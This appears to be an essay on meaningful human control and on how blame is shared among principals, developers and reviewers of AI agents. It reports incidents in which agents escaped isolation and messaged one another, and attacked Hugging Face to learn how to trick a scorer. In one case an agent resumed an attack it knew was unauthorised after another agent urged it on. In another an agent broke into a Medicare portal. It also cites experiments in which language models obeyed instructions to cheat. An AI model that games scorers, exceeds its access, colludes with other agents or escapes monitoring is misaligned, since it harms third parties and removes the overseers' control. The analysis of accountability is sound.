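The proposal builds on the idea of meaningful human control. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many authors agreed that humans must keep some control but disagreed about what makes it meaningful. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

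A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour depends on the relevant reasons of the relevant people. We test this by asking what the system would have done if those reasons had been different. The secretary agent tracks the need for confidentiality if it withholds a manuscript because the manuscript is unpublished, and would have sent it if a journal had already published it.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and can bear moral responsibility for it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) notes that if the operators are not at fault, responsibility may move to designers who failed to understand the system properly.

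Neither condition requires anyone to approve each step, so the head of the research group could have meaningful control over an agent she isn't watching. The clerk may lack that control even though she approves every batch. If the log doesn't show which patients need their appointments, her approval doesn't make the cancellations depend on what the patients need.

Much depends on which reasons the system tracks. In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguished near ("proximal") reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distant ("distal") ones, such as plans, values and the commitments that come with a role. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) gives steering, overtaking and going home as driving examples, from nearest to most distant. A self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly and still fail to follow its owner's plan to get home safely rather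 than quickly. The secretary agent likewise tracked a near reason, that the slot was taken, but missed a distant one, that a supervisor owes her students time.

It also matters whether these are the reasons a person acts on or the reasons she ought to act on. Suppose the head of the group finds students tiresome and is glad when the agent turns them away. The agent is tracking what she wants, but Herman Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful control requires it to track the reasons that really count, whatever she wants. He sees a difficulty with his own view. If something is a reason for everybody, an agent that responds to it isn't responding to one person's reasons, so we can't use tracking to find out who is responsible. Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in question belong to her role, because she has a duty to supervise these students and not just the reason anybody may have to help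 them.

### Writing the agenda

Tracking and tracing are general requirements, and *Meaningful human control* points out that somebody still has to say what properties a system needs in order to meet them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) made one suggestion for weapons, that people draw up "advance control directives" before they deploy an autonomous system. Baum and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents in general, which they call a normative agenda. It is a written statement of the terms on which the agent works, and it contains four kinds of entry:

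- *Purposes*: what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- *Boundaries*: what it may and may not do. For example, it may not send an unpublished manuscript outside the group.
- *Considerations*: the reasons to weigh when the rules don't settle a case, such as the importance of supervising students.
- *Triggers*: the conditions for handing a decision back. The agent might have to ask before it refuses the same student twice.

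A manager who delegates to a person also sets goals beforehand and judges the results afterwards, but she can leave much unsaid. A human secretary learns what matters from training and from working in the office, and can ask when unsure. An agent has no such background, so the head of the group must write down things she may never have put into words.

She can start from her roles. As a supervisor she owes students her time, and as an employee she must follow the university's confidentiality rules. But roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day a report is due to the research funder. She may also privately hold a stricter view of confidentiality than the university does, and then she has to choose which standard to give the agent.

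She can't foresee every exception either. The agent may ordinarily decline requests from journalists she doesn't know, but a request that looks like one of these might come from an old collaborator who also writes for a newspaper. The agenda should therefore state reasons as well as rules, because an agent given the purpose of a rule is more likely to recognise an exception.

An agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. For this, Baum and colleagues mention training, limits within the agent's own software, and outside barriers, such as a monitor that pauses the agent or a network that blocks certain connections. Barriers alone can enforce some entries but not others. Software can stop the agent from attaching files from a certain folder, whether or not the agent understands confidentiality, but no barrier can ensure that the agent gives students their due.

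### Running, inspecting and revising

The head of the group writes an agenda and preferably tries it in a simulation before the agent runs under it. Afterwards she compares what the agent did with the agenda and revises the agenda for the next run. Baum and colleagues call this a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

Besides catching errors, inspection can show her standards that she held but had not written down. She may not realize how much she cares about supervision until she sees a week of refusals. Inspection also turns up cases that the agenda left open, where the agent had to choose between two considerations and she must now decide which should have taken priority. And it gives other people a chance to object, such as a student who thinks that even the revised agenda gives too much weight to journalists.

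For this to work, the software must let the head of the group state reasons together with their exceptions. She must also be able to read the record of what the agent did against those reasons, which she can't do if it has a million entries, and her revisions must take effect before the next run. Baum and colleagues think current agents probably don't meet these requirements in any demanding sense. They conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight and can't yet have it, organisations should postpone using them, which is a stronger position than most supporters of human review take.

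Inspection may be the weakest part of the proposal. An agent that handles 40 items an hour gets through 1,600 in a 40-hour week, and the reviewers in the previous section grew careless over much less. The head of the group could have software summarise the week, but then she relies on the summary. Baum and colleagues concede that a principal without support will be unable to do this work, however good the software is, and they leave the question of when inspectors stop paying attention to future research. So far they have offered a philosophical argument but no experiment showing that people can do this well.

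### Whether setting the terms fulfils a duty

Designers of oversight usually decide first how people will control a system, and ask later who is responsible if the control fails. Baum and colleagues think responsibility gaps can arise between these two steps. They try to remove the second step by arguing that to set an agent's terms is already to carry out a responsibility:

1. A person's role can give her a duty to guard against the harms that her activities impose on others.
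2. The agenda sets out the reasons that her role gives her, so it rests on the same role as the duty.
3. When the activity is using an AI agent, guarding against those harms consists in writing the agenda, checking what the agent does against it, and revising it.
4. So a principal who does these things properly is discharging her duty, and that role requires nothing more of her.

Suppose her agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person. She did not foresee that message and could not have stopped it, since she delegated to avoid looking at every message. On this account, we should judge her by whether her agenda protected what her role required her to protect, and whether she inspected the agent's work as carefully as the risk warranted.

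Premise 3 seems too strong. The head of the group should probably also warn collaborators that an AI agent reads their drafts. If a draft leaks, she should tell its author at once, so that he can limit the damage. Neither is obviously a way of writing, checking or revising an agenda. Baum and colleagues do count the decision whether to use the agent as part of the practice, and they could count warnings as well. But if they add everything a careful person would do, the premise amounts only to the claim that guarding against harm consists in guarding against harm. A safer claim is that the agenda is a large part of the duty. A good agenda would then be evidence, but not proof, that she took care.

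### Four kinds of failure

Baum and colleagues divide fault between the principal and the developer based on four ways the process can fail. The examples in the table are invented.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The principal leaves out something her role requires | She never says that students matter | The principal |
| Translation | The software can't give the agent the agenda in a usable form | It turns a reason with exceptions into a fixed score | The developer |
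| Compliance | The agent doesn't follow the terms it has | It sends out a manuscript despite a clear ban | The developer |
| Inspection | Nobody checks the record against the agenda | She stops reading the record | The principal, or the developer if the record is unreadable |

If harm occurs although nothing on this list has gone wrong, the principal is strictly answerable for it without being to blame.

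It can be hard to tell these failures apart. Suppose the agenda included the instruction "protect confidential material" and the agent forwarded an unlabeled draft. The developer will call this a failure of specification because the instruction was vague, while the head of the group will call it a failure of compliance because any competent secretary would have understood. They could run the agent again with a clearer instruction. If it still forwards the draft, the developer has the weaker case. If it doesn't, they still have to settle how clearly a customer must write, which depends on what the developer told customers to expect. A company that advertises an agent for people with no training can't demand expertly drafted instructions from them.

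### The illusion of control

An organisation could produce an impressive agenda, log and history of revisions to satisfy a regulator without changing how the agent behaves. Baum and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They admit that their account doesn't prevent such a pretence, but answer that it at least allows us to recognise one. A sham agenda is a checklist without reasons, and a sham inspection files the records without following what the agent did over time. They add that the principal remains answerable however neat the paperwork is.

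Their first sign is easy to fake, because anyone can write a thoughtful-sounding list of reasons, or have a language model write one. A better test uses the idea of tracking. If the agent tracks the agenda, its behaviour should change when the agenda does. The head of the group could instruct the agent, in a simulation, to put supervision ahead of interviews, and see whether it refuses fewer students. If nothing changes, she has no control over this, however well she wrote the instruction. An outsider could run the same test without trusting her account.

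The test doesn't show that anyone reads the record. To check that, an outsider would have to look for changes made to the agenda because of something the agent did. If nobody has changed the agenda after a year of use, either it is unusually good or nobody is reading it.

### Moral luck

Philosophers speak of moral luck when our judgement of a person depends on something she could not control. If two drivers are equally careless but only one hits a child, we blame that driver more, even though the difference was luck.

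One objection to judging people by the terms they set in advance is that it means treating bad luck as fault, because luck still affects how others judge those terms. Suppose the heads of two research groups write the same agenda, and neither mentions supervision. In one group, no student happens to need help at short notice. In the other, a student who can't get an appointment gives up her degree. The omission did harm in only one group by luck, but people will say that the second agenda was inadequate, as if its author had been more careless than her colleague.

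Baum and colleagues reply that answerability doesn't depend on how things turned out. The unlucky principal must explain herself, but she can escape blame if she could not reasonably have anticipated the problem. They add that accepting a role partly means accepting the luck that comes with it.

This seems right about blame. If leaving out supervision was careless, it was equally careless in both groups, and the lucky author is as much at fault as the other. But only the unlucky author is likely to face questions, because nobody complains to the lucky one. And once a student has left, everyone who reads the agenda will notice what is missing, so it is hard to judge fairly what its author should have noticed beforehand. It would help to keep dated copies of each version, with a note of what she had learned from inspection by then. If she had already seen two students fail to get appointments,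 her plea of bad luck would be weak.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It intended to keep the agents separate from one another and off the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

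Baum and colleagues' account does not cover this event, because they exclude cases in which agents act jointly or the principal is an institution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because it recognised in its reasoning that the attack was unauthorised, and resumed when another agent told it to go. An agenda could deal with that by naming the people whose permission counts. It is harder to write terms for an agent that only passes on a useful note, because that agent may break none of its own rules and still help hundreds of others to do damage.

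The four kinds of failure still help describe what went wrong. OpenAI was both developer and principal, so it must answer for whichever failure we find.

Under the terms, the agents had no good way to give up. According to OpenAI, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. OpenAI says it is now expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely. Some agents also failed to comply, carrying on after questioning in their reasoning whether the attack was allowed, while others refused to take part.

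The failure to inspect matters most for judging blame. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realise how significant this was. OpenAI also had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's technical report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

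OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But about six weeks before the attack, a team had seen an agent on the internet, which was a clear sign, even without hindsight, that the barrier meant to keep agents off it had failed. So someone was probably at fault, although the fault may lie less with any one engineer than with whoever should have made sure that such observations reached the right people.

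Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In its first public account, on 21 July, ten days after the attack began, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had been trying to get the solutions to the test. In its fuller account of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred".

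OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues, two from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at its offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They found that the agents had focused more on the scorer than on the solutions, which corrected part of what OpenAI had said in July. But OpenAI set the dates and topics they could cover, and it could remove confidential information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

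They did not examine how OpenAI conducted its own investigation or whether its planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full inquiry should cover both the causes of such behaviour and the remedies, and admits this could take weeks or months. So the public has independent evidence about what the agents did, but depends mostly on OpenAI's word for why nobody stopped them.

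### The Medicare portal

A second incident, in June 2026, is more like the secretary agent's mistakes because it began with ordinary office work. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it entered non-public parts of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It looked at internal files and credentials there and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

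The principal is again an institution, so Baum and colleagues' account fits only by analogy. We can't tell from the published facts whether OpenAI's instructions ruled out non-public data. If they did, the agent failed to follow them, and if they didn't, OpenAI failed to specify a limit that a human researcher would take for granted, since nobody has to tell her not to break into a government website. OpenAI must answer for what happened in either case, because it both built the agent and set the task.

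OpenAI learned of the access only in August, during a review of past incidents begun because of Hugging Face. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI spends more than US$500,000 a day to have its models help search about 50 petabytes of data for the review. It had already notified over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. So for months the company had kept records without reading them closely enough to notice that its agents were entering other people's systems.

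| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | From 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learned of its role | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public account or apology | 21 July and 26 August | Late September and 6 October |

OpenAI notified the Australian government 12 weeks after the event, by emailing a publicly listed address. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, the message took several more days to reach the country's cyber security centre, so OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in late September. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported the company's apology on 29 September.

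A week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that he began with an apology and said, "Our response here was not good enough." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

Kwon explained that the situation was new and that the company had wanted to learn more before it spoke to those affected. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff had treated the matter as technical and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. These are partial excuses at best. By August the situation was no longer so new, because OpenAI had dealt with the Hugging Face incident in July and had made its role public within about a day of discovering it. Hugging Face, however, already knew that somebody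 had attacked it and had said so publicly. OpenAI was slower to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, which didn't know about the intrusion and, Kwon agreed, might never have found out if OpenAI had not written.

OpenAI could have begun to answer before it had a full technical explanation. In August, it could have told Services Australia that an agent had entered the portal and that it did not yet know why. Its first account of the Hugging Face incident was useful even though it was partly mistaken. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people "even with partial information". KBC reports that OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours.

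The Medicare case also shows a weakness in strict answerability. Under this theory, a victim has the power to demand an explanation, but a victim who doesn't know that anything has happened can't use it. An answerable party who knows of the harm therefore needs a further duty to tell the victim without waiting to be asked.

At the time, OpenAI decided for itself whether to tell anyone. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in November 2026 Albanese accepted the recommendations of a rapid review, which included mandatory reporting by AI companies, and promised a regulator that could impose large penalties. The review also proposed a separate offence for a company whose model engages in harmful activity that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Companies would then have a duty under criminal law to guard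 against harm, but unlike strict answerability, the offence would apply only to companies at fault.

OpenAI itself seems unlikely to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. The apology, the testimony and the promised changes came without any finding of liability.

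## How people assign blame in experiments

Psychologists study whom people actually blame when a machine does harm, leaving the question of who deserves blame to philosophers. Participants usually read a short invented story and rate everyone in it. The patient and the clinic's manager will judge the clerk without a theory of responsibility, as would a jury, so these experiments give some idea of how much they would blame her.

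### Whether reviewers feel responsible

In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, 274 people watched ten short videos of a delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions, and the participant had seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Some participants could pick any of the six, while for others the software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one.

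People who had only one action to choose from felt less responsible than everyone else. People with two actions felt about as responsible as people with six. Those with one action also felt that they had less influence on what happened and knew less about it, so their sense of responsibility roughly followed the control and epistemic conditions.

The people with one action also made the best decisions, but they deserve little credit because the software never greyed out the right action in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy, so the last one left had to be right. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two made no significant difference to accuracy, so in this task the software made the drone safer only when it left a single action.

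Participants' views of the developer's responsibility didn't depend on how many actions they could choose from, and their views of the AI's responsibility changed little. People who felt less responsible themselves apparently didn't hold the developer more responsible. An organisation that narrows its reviewers' choices in this way may end up with nobody who feels responsible for the outcome.

In the tenth round every action led to a crash. Participants with several actions could not have prevented it, but they didn't know this, and they still felt responsible when they filled in the questionnaire right after the round. (Some may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they could have prevented.) So feeling responsible is not a reliable sign of having had control. The clerk also has more than one option, since she can approve or refuse, and she might well feel responsible at least until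 she notices that the agent resubmits every batch she refuses.

The participants weren't experts, and no real drone was at risk. Someone who reviews an agent's work every day for a year may feel differently about it.

### Whether people blame the person or the machine

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver steers while the other watches and can override, and either can be a person or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death.

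In some stories the first driver was steering safely until the second swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whichever driver had made the mistake, and it made almost no difference whether that driver was human. In the first study, which had 786 participants, making the mistake added more than 60 points to a driver's rating.

In other stories the first driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to step in, so both made a mistake. Participants in the first study rated human drivers about 17 points higher than machines in these stories. Having a person as the second driver also seemed to lower the machine's rating. A machine that steered towards the pedestrian got 68 points when the second driver was another machine, but 57 for the same action when the second driver was a person. A second study found a similar drop, from 76 points for a fully autonomous car to 60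 for a car with a person watching.

Participants thought the human and machine drivers equally competent, so a low opinion of machines doesn't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. The "machine" rating in these comparisons combines ratings of the car with ratings of the company that made it.

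That last detail makes the results more relevant to the clinic, because the company is the party that could pay. The clinic's agent was on course to cancel 40 needed appointments, and the clerk failed to step in. If people judge the clinic case as they judged the car cases, they will blame the developer less because the clerk was there. Kiener would call this a mistake, since the clerk's failure doesn't make the developer's any smaller.

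Awad and colleagues worry that juries would make the same mistake and let manufacturers off too lightly, and they suggest that federal safety rules may work better than lawsuits. They cite a fatal 2016 crash in which neither a Tesla's Autopilot system nor its driver detected a lorry against a bright sky. Rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence of this. One crash is weak support for a claim about juries, who hear far more evidence than newspaper readers or people in an online study.

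*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* tested something closer to a duty to review. Participants judged the people and organisations connected with a supervised or fully autonomous AI or robot that had done wrong. When the machine was supervised, they held the supervisor more responsible and thought the supervisor deserved more punishment, but they held everyone else connected with the machine less responsible. When the wrongdoer was a human employee, supervision raised the ratings of both the supervisor and the employer. People may therefore think that supervision connects an employer more closely to what its staff do, but that a machine's supervisor takes on responsibility that others would otherwise bear. This difference seems hard to justify, since an employer chooses how to arrange supervision in both cases.

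### Machines that only give warnings

A machine can affect how people judge its user even if it never acts. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant could give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower if the assistant had been active than if it had been switched off, and the assistant 47 points higher. The type of warning made no difference. Most participants also described the assistant as a tool, which is odd because we don't normally hold tools responsible.

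Participants gave an active assistant about as much responsibility as the driver when the driver avoided the crash, but 68 points less when the driver crashed. This pattern favors the manufacturer, because its product shares the credit for successes while the driver takes most of the blame for failures.

In a smaller study with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the assistant with an ordinary warning device that involved no AI. Participants did not hold the device more responsible when it was active. The researchers conclude that people share responsibility only with AI. The device's ratings support this well, but the driver's ratings support it less, because they still fell by 17 points. That fall was not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it was more than half as large as the fall with the AI assistant. Some participants may have thought that a driver who responds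 to any warning is taking more care.

### Whose idea it was

The most recent of these studies, *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), involves an AI that acts by itself. Carro and Lagnado asked British and American participants about a theft from bank accounts. They varied who had the idea and whether a person or an AI carried out the theft. The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

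| What happened | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person tells the AI to hack the accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI tells the person to hack the accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, and the person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

Participants considered who chose the crime, but in every role they blamed a person more than an AI. Even the person who innocently asked for money got 50 points of blame, nearly twice as many as an AI that made the same request. In another version, an AI seeking influence came up with both the goal and the method. The ratings hardly changed, and the person still got 49.

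Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story, which had failed to run security tests. Participants thought the developer had contributed about as much to the theft as the AI had. Ratings of the AI stayed much the same, but ratings of the user fell, even though the new story also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should if anything have counted against the user.

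In the last study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. Participants gave the user who had innocently asked for money 28 points of blame instead of 50, although the user's actions were the same and nobody had told participants to divide a fixed amount of blame. If people judge this way, a clinic could look better just by describing its agent as a collection of parts.

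People were more lenient towards the machine in the car studies than in these, probably because both drivers had failed to avoid a pedestrian, whereas the user here had only made a vague request. A clerk who approves a bad batch has made a mistake of her own, so she is more like the driver who didn't step in than the user who asked for money.

### How a machine's output affects the verdict on a person

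Radiologists already review scans with software that has its own opinion. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, which appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In every version of that story the radiologist made the same mistake, but the software varied:

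- When the story mentioned no AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient.
- When the AI had missed the bleed as well, 50% did.
- When the AI had found the bleed, nearly 75% did.
- When the AI had missed it and participants learned how often the AI wrongly clears a scan, about a third did.

Participants had some reason to be harsher when the AI had found the bleed. A radiologist who has seen a warning knows more than one who hasn't, and overruling it without good reason is a worse mistake than missing something nobody pointed out. How much worse depends on how often the warnings are right. In an invented example, 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the software flags 18 of those and 98 of the 980 healthy scans. Only 18 of its 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct, so a radiologist who overruled one would usually be right. People who know only that the software was right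 this time are judging with hindsight.

Bernstein thinks people tend to regard AI as magic and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that AI makes mistakes. That would explain the last result on the list. Another explanation is that people infer the bleed was probably hard to see if a generally good system missed it too.

The same researchers then varied how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist had found none. For half of them, the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag. For the others, the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it, and missed the bleeding both times. In the first group, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% in the second. According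 to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the second figure is close to the result when no AI was involved.

This seems reasonable, since looking twice takes more care. But the radiologist who looked twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the flag, and the experiment didn't separate the effects of these two things on participants' judgments. The difference matters for the clerk, because rereading the same list of labels would be pointless, whereas checking a patient's record before seeing the agent's label might reveal a mistake. The experiment also doesn't show whether a second look protects a reviewer from blame when the software misses the problem too, which is closer to the clerk's situation.

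### Whether it is safer to agree with the machine

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked members of the American and German public and 248 German doctors to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's treatment decision was. In the scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer comes to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. The researchers included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a jury.

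| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups were hardest on the doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose, and so went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, it made little difference whether the doctor accepted, apparently because the AI's support made up for departing from normal practice. The differences are small, though, and every average is above the middle of the scale. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern among 2,000 American adults, so the result doesn't rest on one survey.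 The newer data come from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

Together with the radiology experiments, this suggests that a reviewer who wants to avoid blame should usually agree with the machine. A radiologist who missed the bleed along with the AI was blamed no more than one who worked without it, but one who overruled a correct AI was blamed much more. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, one of the researchers: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to cause patients unnecessary scans, tests and worry.

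A cautious radiologist at least errs on the side of looking again, but when the clerk agrees with the agent, she cancels appointments. If she learns that nobody criticises her for making the same mistake as the agent, she has a reason to approve doubtful cancellations, the kind that harmed the patient.

### Whether delegation makes people less honest

Blame also depends on what the person giving the instructions wanted. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants saw ten die rolls and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The researchers ran the experiment with 597 people, then again with 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. About half of them did, and the results were similar in both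 runs.

| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | about 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less people had to spell out in their instructions, the more they cheated. Köbis and colleagues think this is because a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without seeing themselves as liars.

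Part of the drop from 50% to 15% may come from the design of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time. The pattern did hold, however, when the researchers looked at the size of the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

Participants in a later experiment gave instructions in ordinary language, as the clinic does. About a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the helper was a person or a machine. Across this die task and another about evading tax, human helpers obeyed between about 25% and 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though they earned more by obeying. Language models obeyed about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the die task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are now old, and newer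 models may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard the researchers tried was an explicit ban on the specific kind of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions.

Suppose the clinic's manager tells the agent to free up as many appointments as possible and hopes it won't be too fussy about which ones. If she suspected that it would cancel real bookings, the vagueness of her instruction doesn't excuse her, even though she never asked for that. Nor is a clerk excused by not knowing what is in the log if he deliberately avoids opening it. A receptionist given the same instruction might have objected. If an agent replaces the receptionist and does as it is told, the clerk may be the only person left who can object.

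Delegating to machines can lead people to act less selfishly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group risks a loss unless its members contribute enough to prevent it. Delegating to people, too, can make selfishness easier. The paper describes an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people who delegated to others tended to choose whoever would give the least to someone else.

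### The missing experiment on approval

A brief search found no experiment in which participants judge who is to blame after someone else approves a language-model agent's planned action and it causes harm. The studies of cars and radiologists come closest, but a safety driver watches the road and a radiologist can examine the scan, while the clerk may have had only the agent's log.

Researchers could test this with the clinic's story by varying whether the log shows which bookings were follow-ups and whether the clerk reads it before approving the batch. If participants blamed a clerk who read an uninformative log as much as one who ignored an informative log, they would be ignoring the epistemic condition. Adding a version without a clerk would show how much her presence lowers the blame placed on the clinic and the developer.

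### Blame given and blame deserved

None of these ratings shows who deserves blame. Describing an AI as two components improved the ratings of its user, but it doesn't change what the user deserves. Philosophers who follow Strawson in tying responsibility to attitudes such as resentment might give the ratings more weight, but participants can rate a stranger in a story without resenting them.

We can still ask whether each difference in blame matches a difference in what somebody knew or could control. The radiologist who overruled a correct warning had evidence that the others lacked, so people had some reason to blame that radiologist more. The machine driver behaved the same way whether a person or another machine was watching, so people had no good reason to blame it less when a person was watching.

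The ratings are more useful as predictions. The predictions are rough because participants judged quickly, alone and with nothing at stake, and most real malpractice claims settle before a jury sees them. The clerk still has reason to worry. She is human, it was her job to supervise, and she made the same mistake as the agent. The clinic and the developer may escape some blame because she was there, which makes her useful to them even if she never catches an error. A moral crumple zone could form this way without anyone planning it.

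She could protect herself somewhat by writing down her opinion of each doubtful booking before she sees the agent's label, and by asking the clinic to record how often the agent is wrong. Before taking the job, she could also ask who will pay if she misses something. The answer depends more on how the law and her employer treat her approval than on what strangers think of her.

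## How laws and professions tie responsibility to review

If the patient sues, the clerk probably won't pay, because in many legal systems her employer must pay for her negligence at work. But a judge can fine a lawyer personally over a court filing he signed. Some rules, like this one, attach responsibility to a signature. Others require an organisation to include a person in the process, or hold the organisation responsible whether or not anyone reviewed anything. Any of these rules is fair only if the person or company it names could have known about the harm and prevented it.

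### Signing for the work

A lawyer who files a document in an American federal court certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that its legal arguments have a proper basis, to the best of her knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule predates chatbots and makes no exception for documents drafted with them.

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023). Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, researched a passenger's claim against an airline using ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the decisions. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He held that signing without any inquiry was bad faith, though he saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool. He also faulted the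 lawyers for standing by the decisions after the court questioned them.

LoDuca trusted an experienced colleague, much as the clerk trusts an agent that has usually been right. But it was fair to hold him responsible for the filing he signed, because he could have looked up the decisions in a legal database and refused to sign when he didn't find them.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming penalized three lawyers differently for signing a filing that cited invented cases. The lawyer who had drafted it with his firm's own AI tool was fined $3,000 and removed from the case. Two colleagues who had signed it without reading it were fined $1,000 each.

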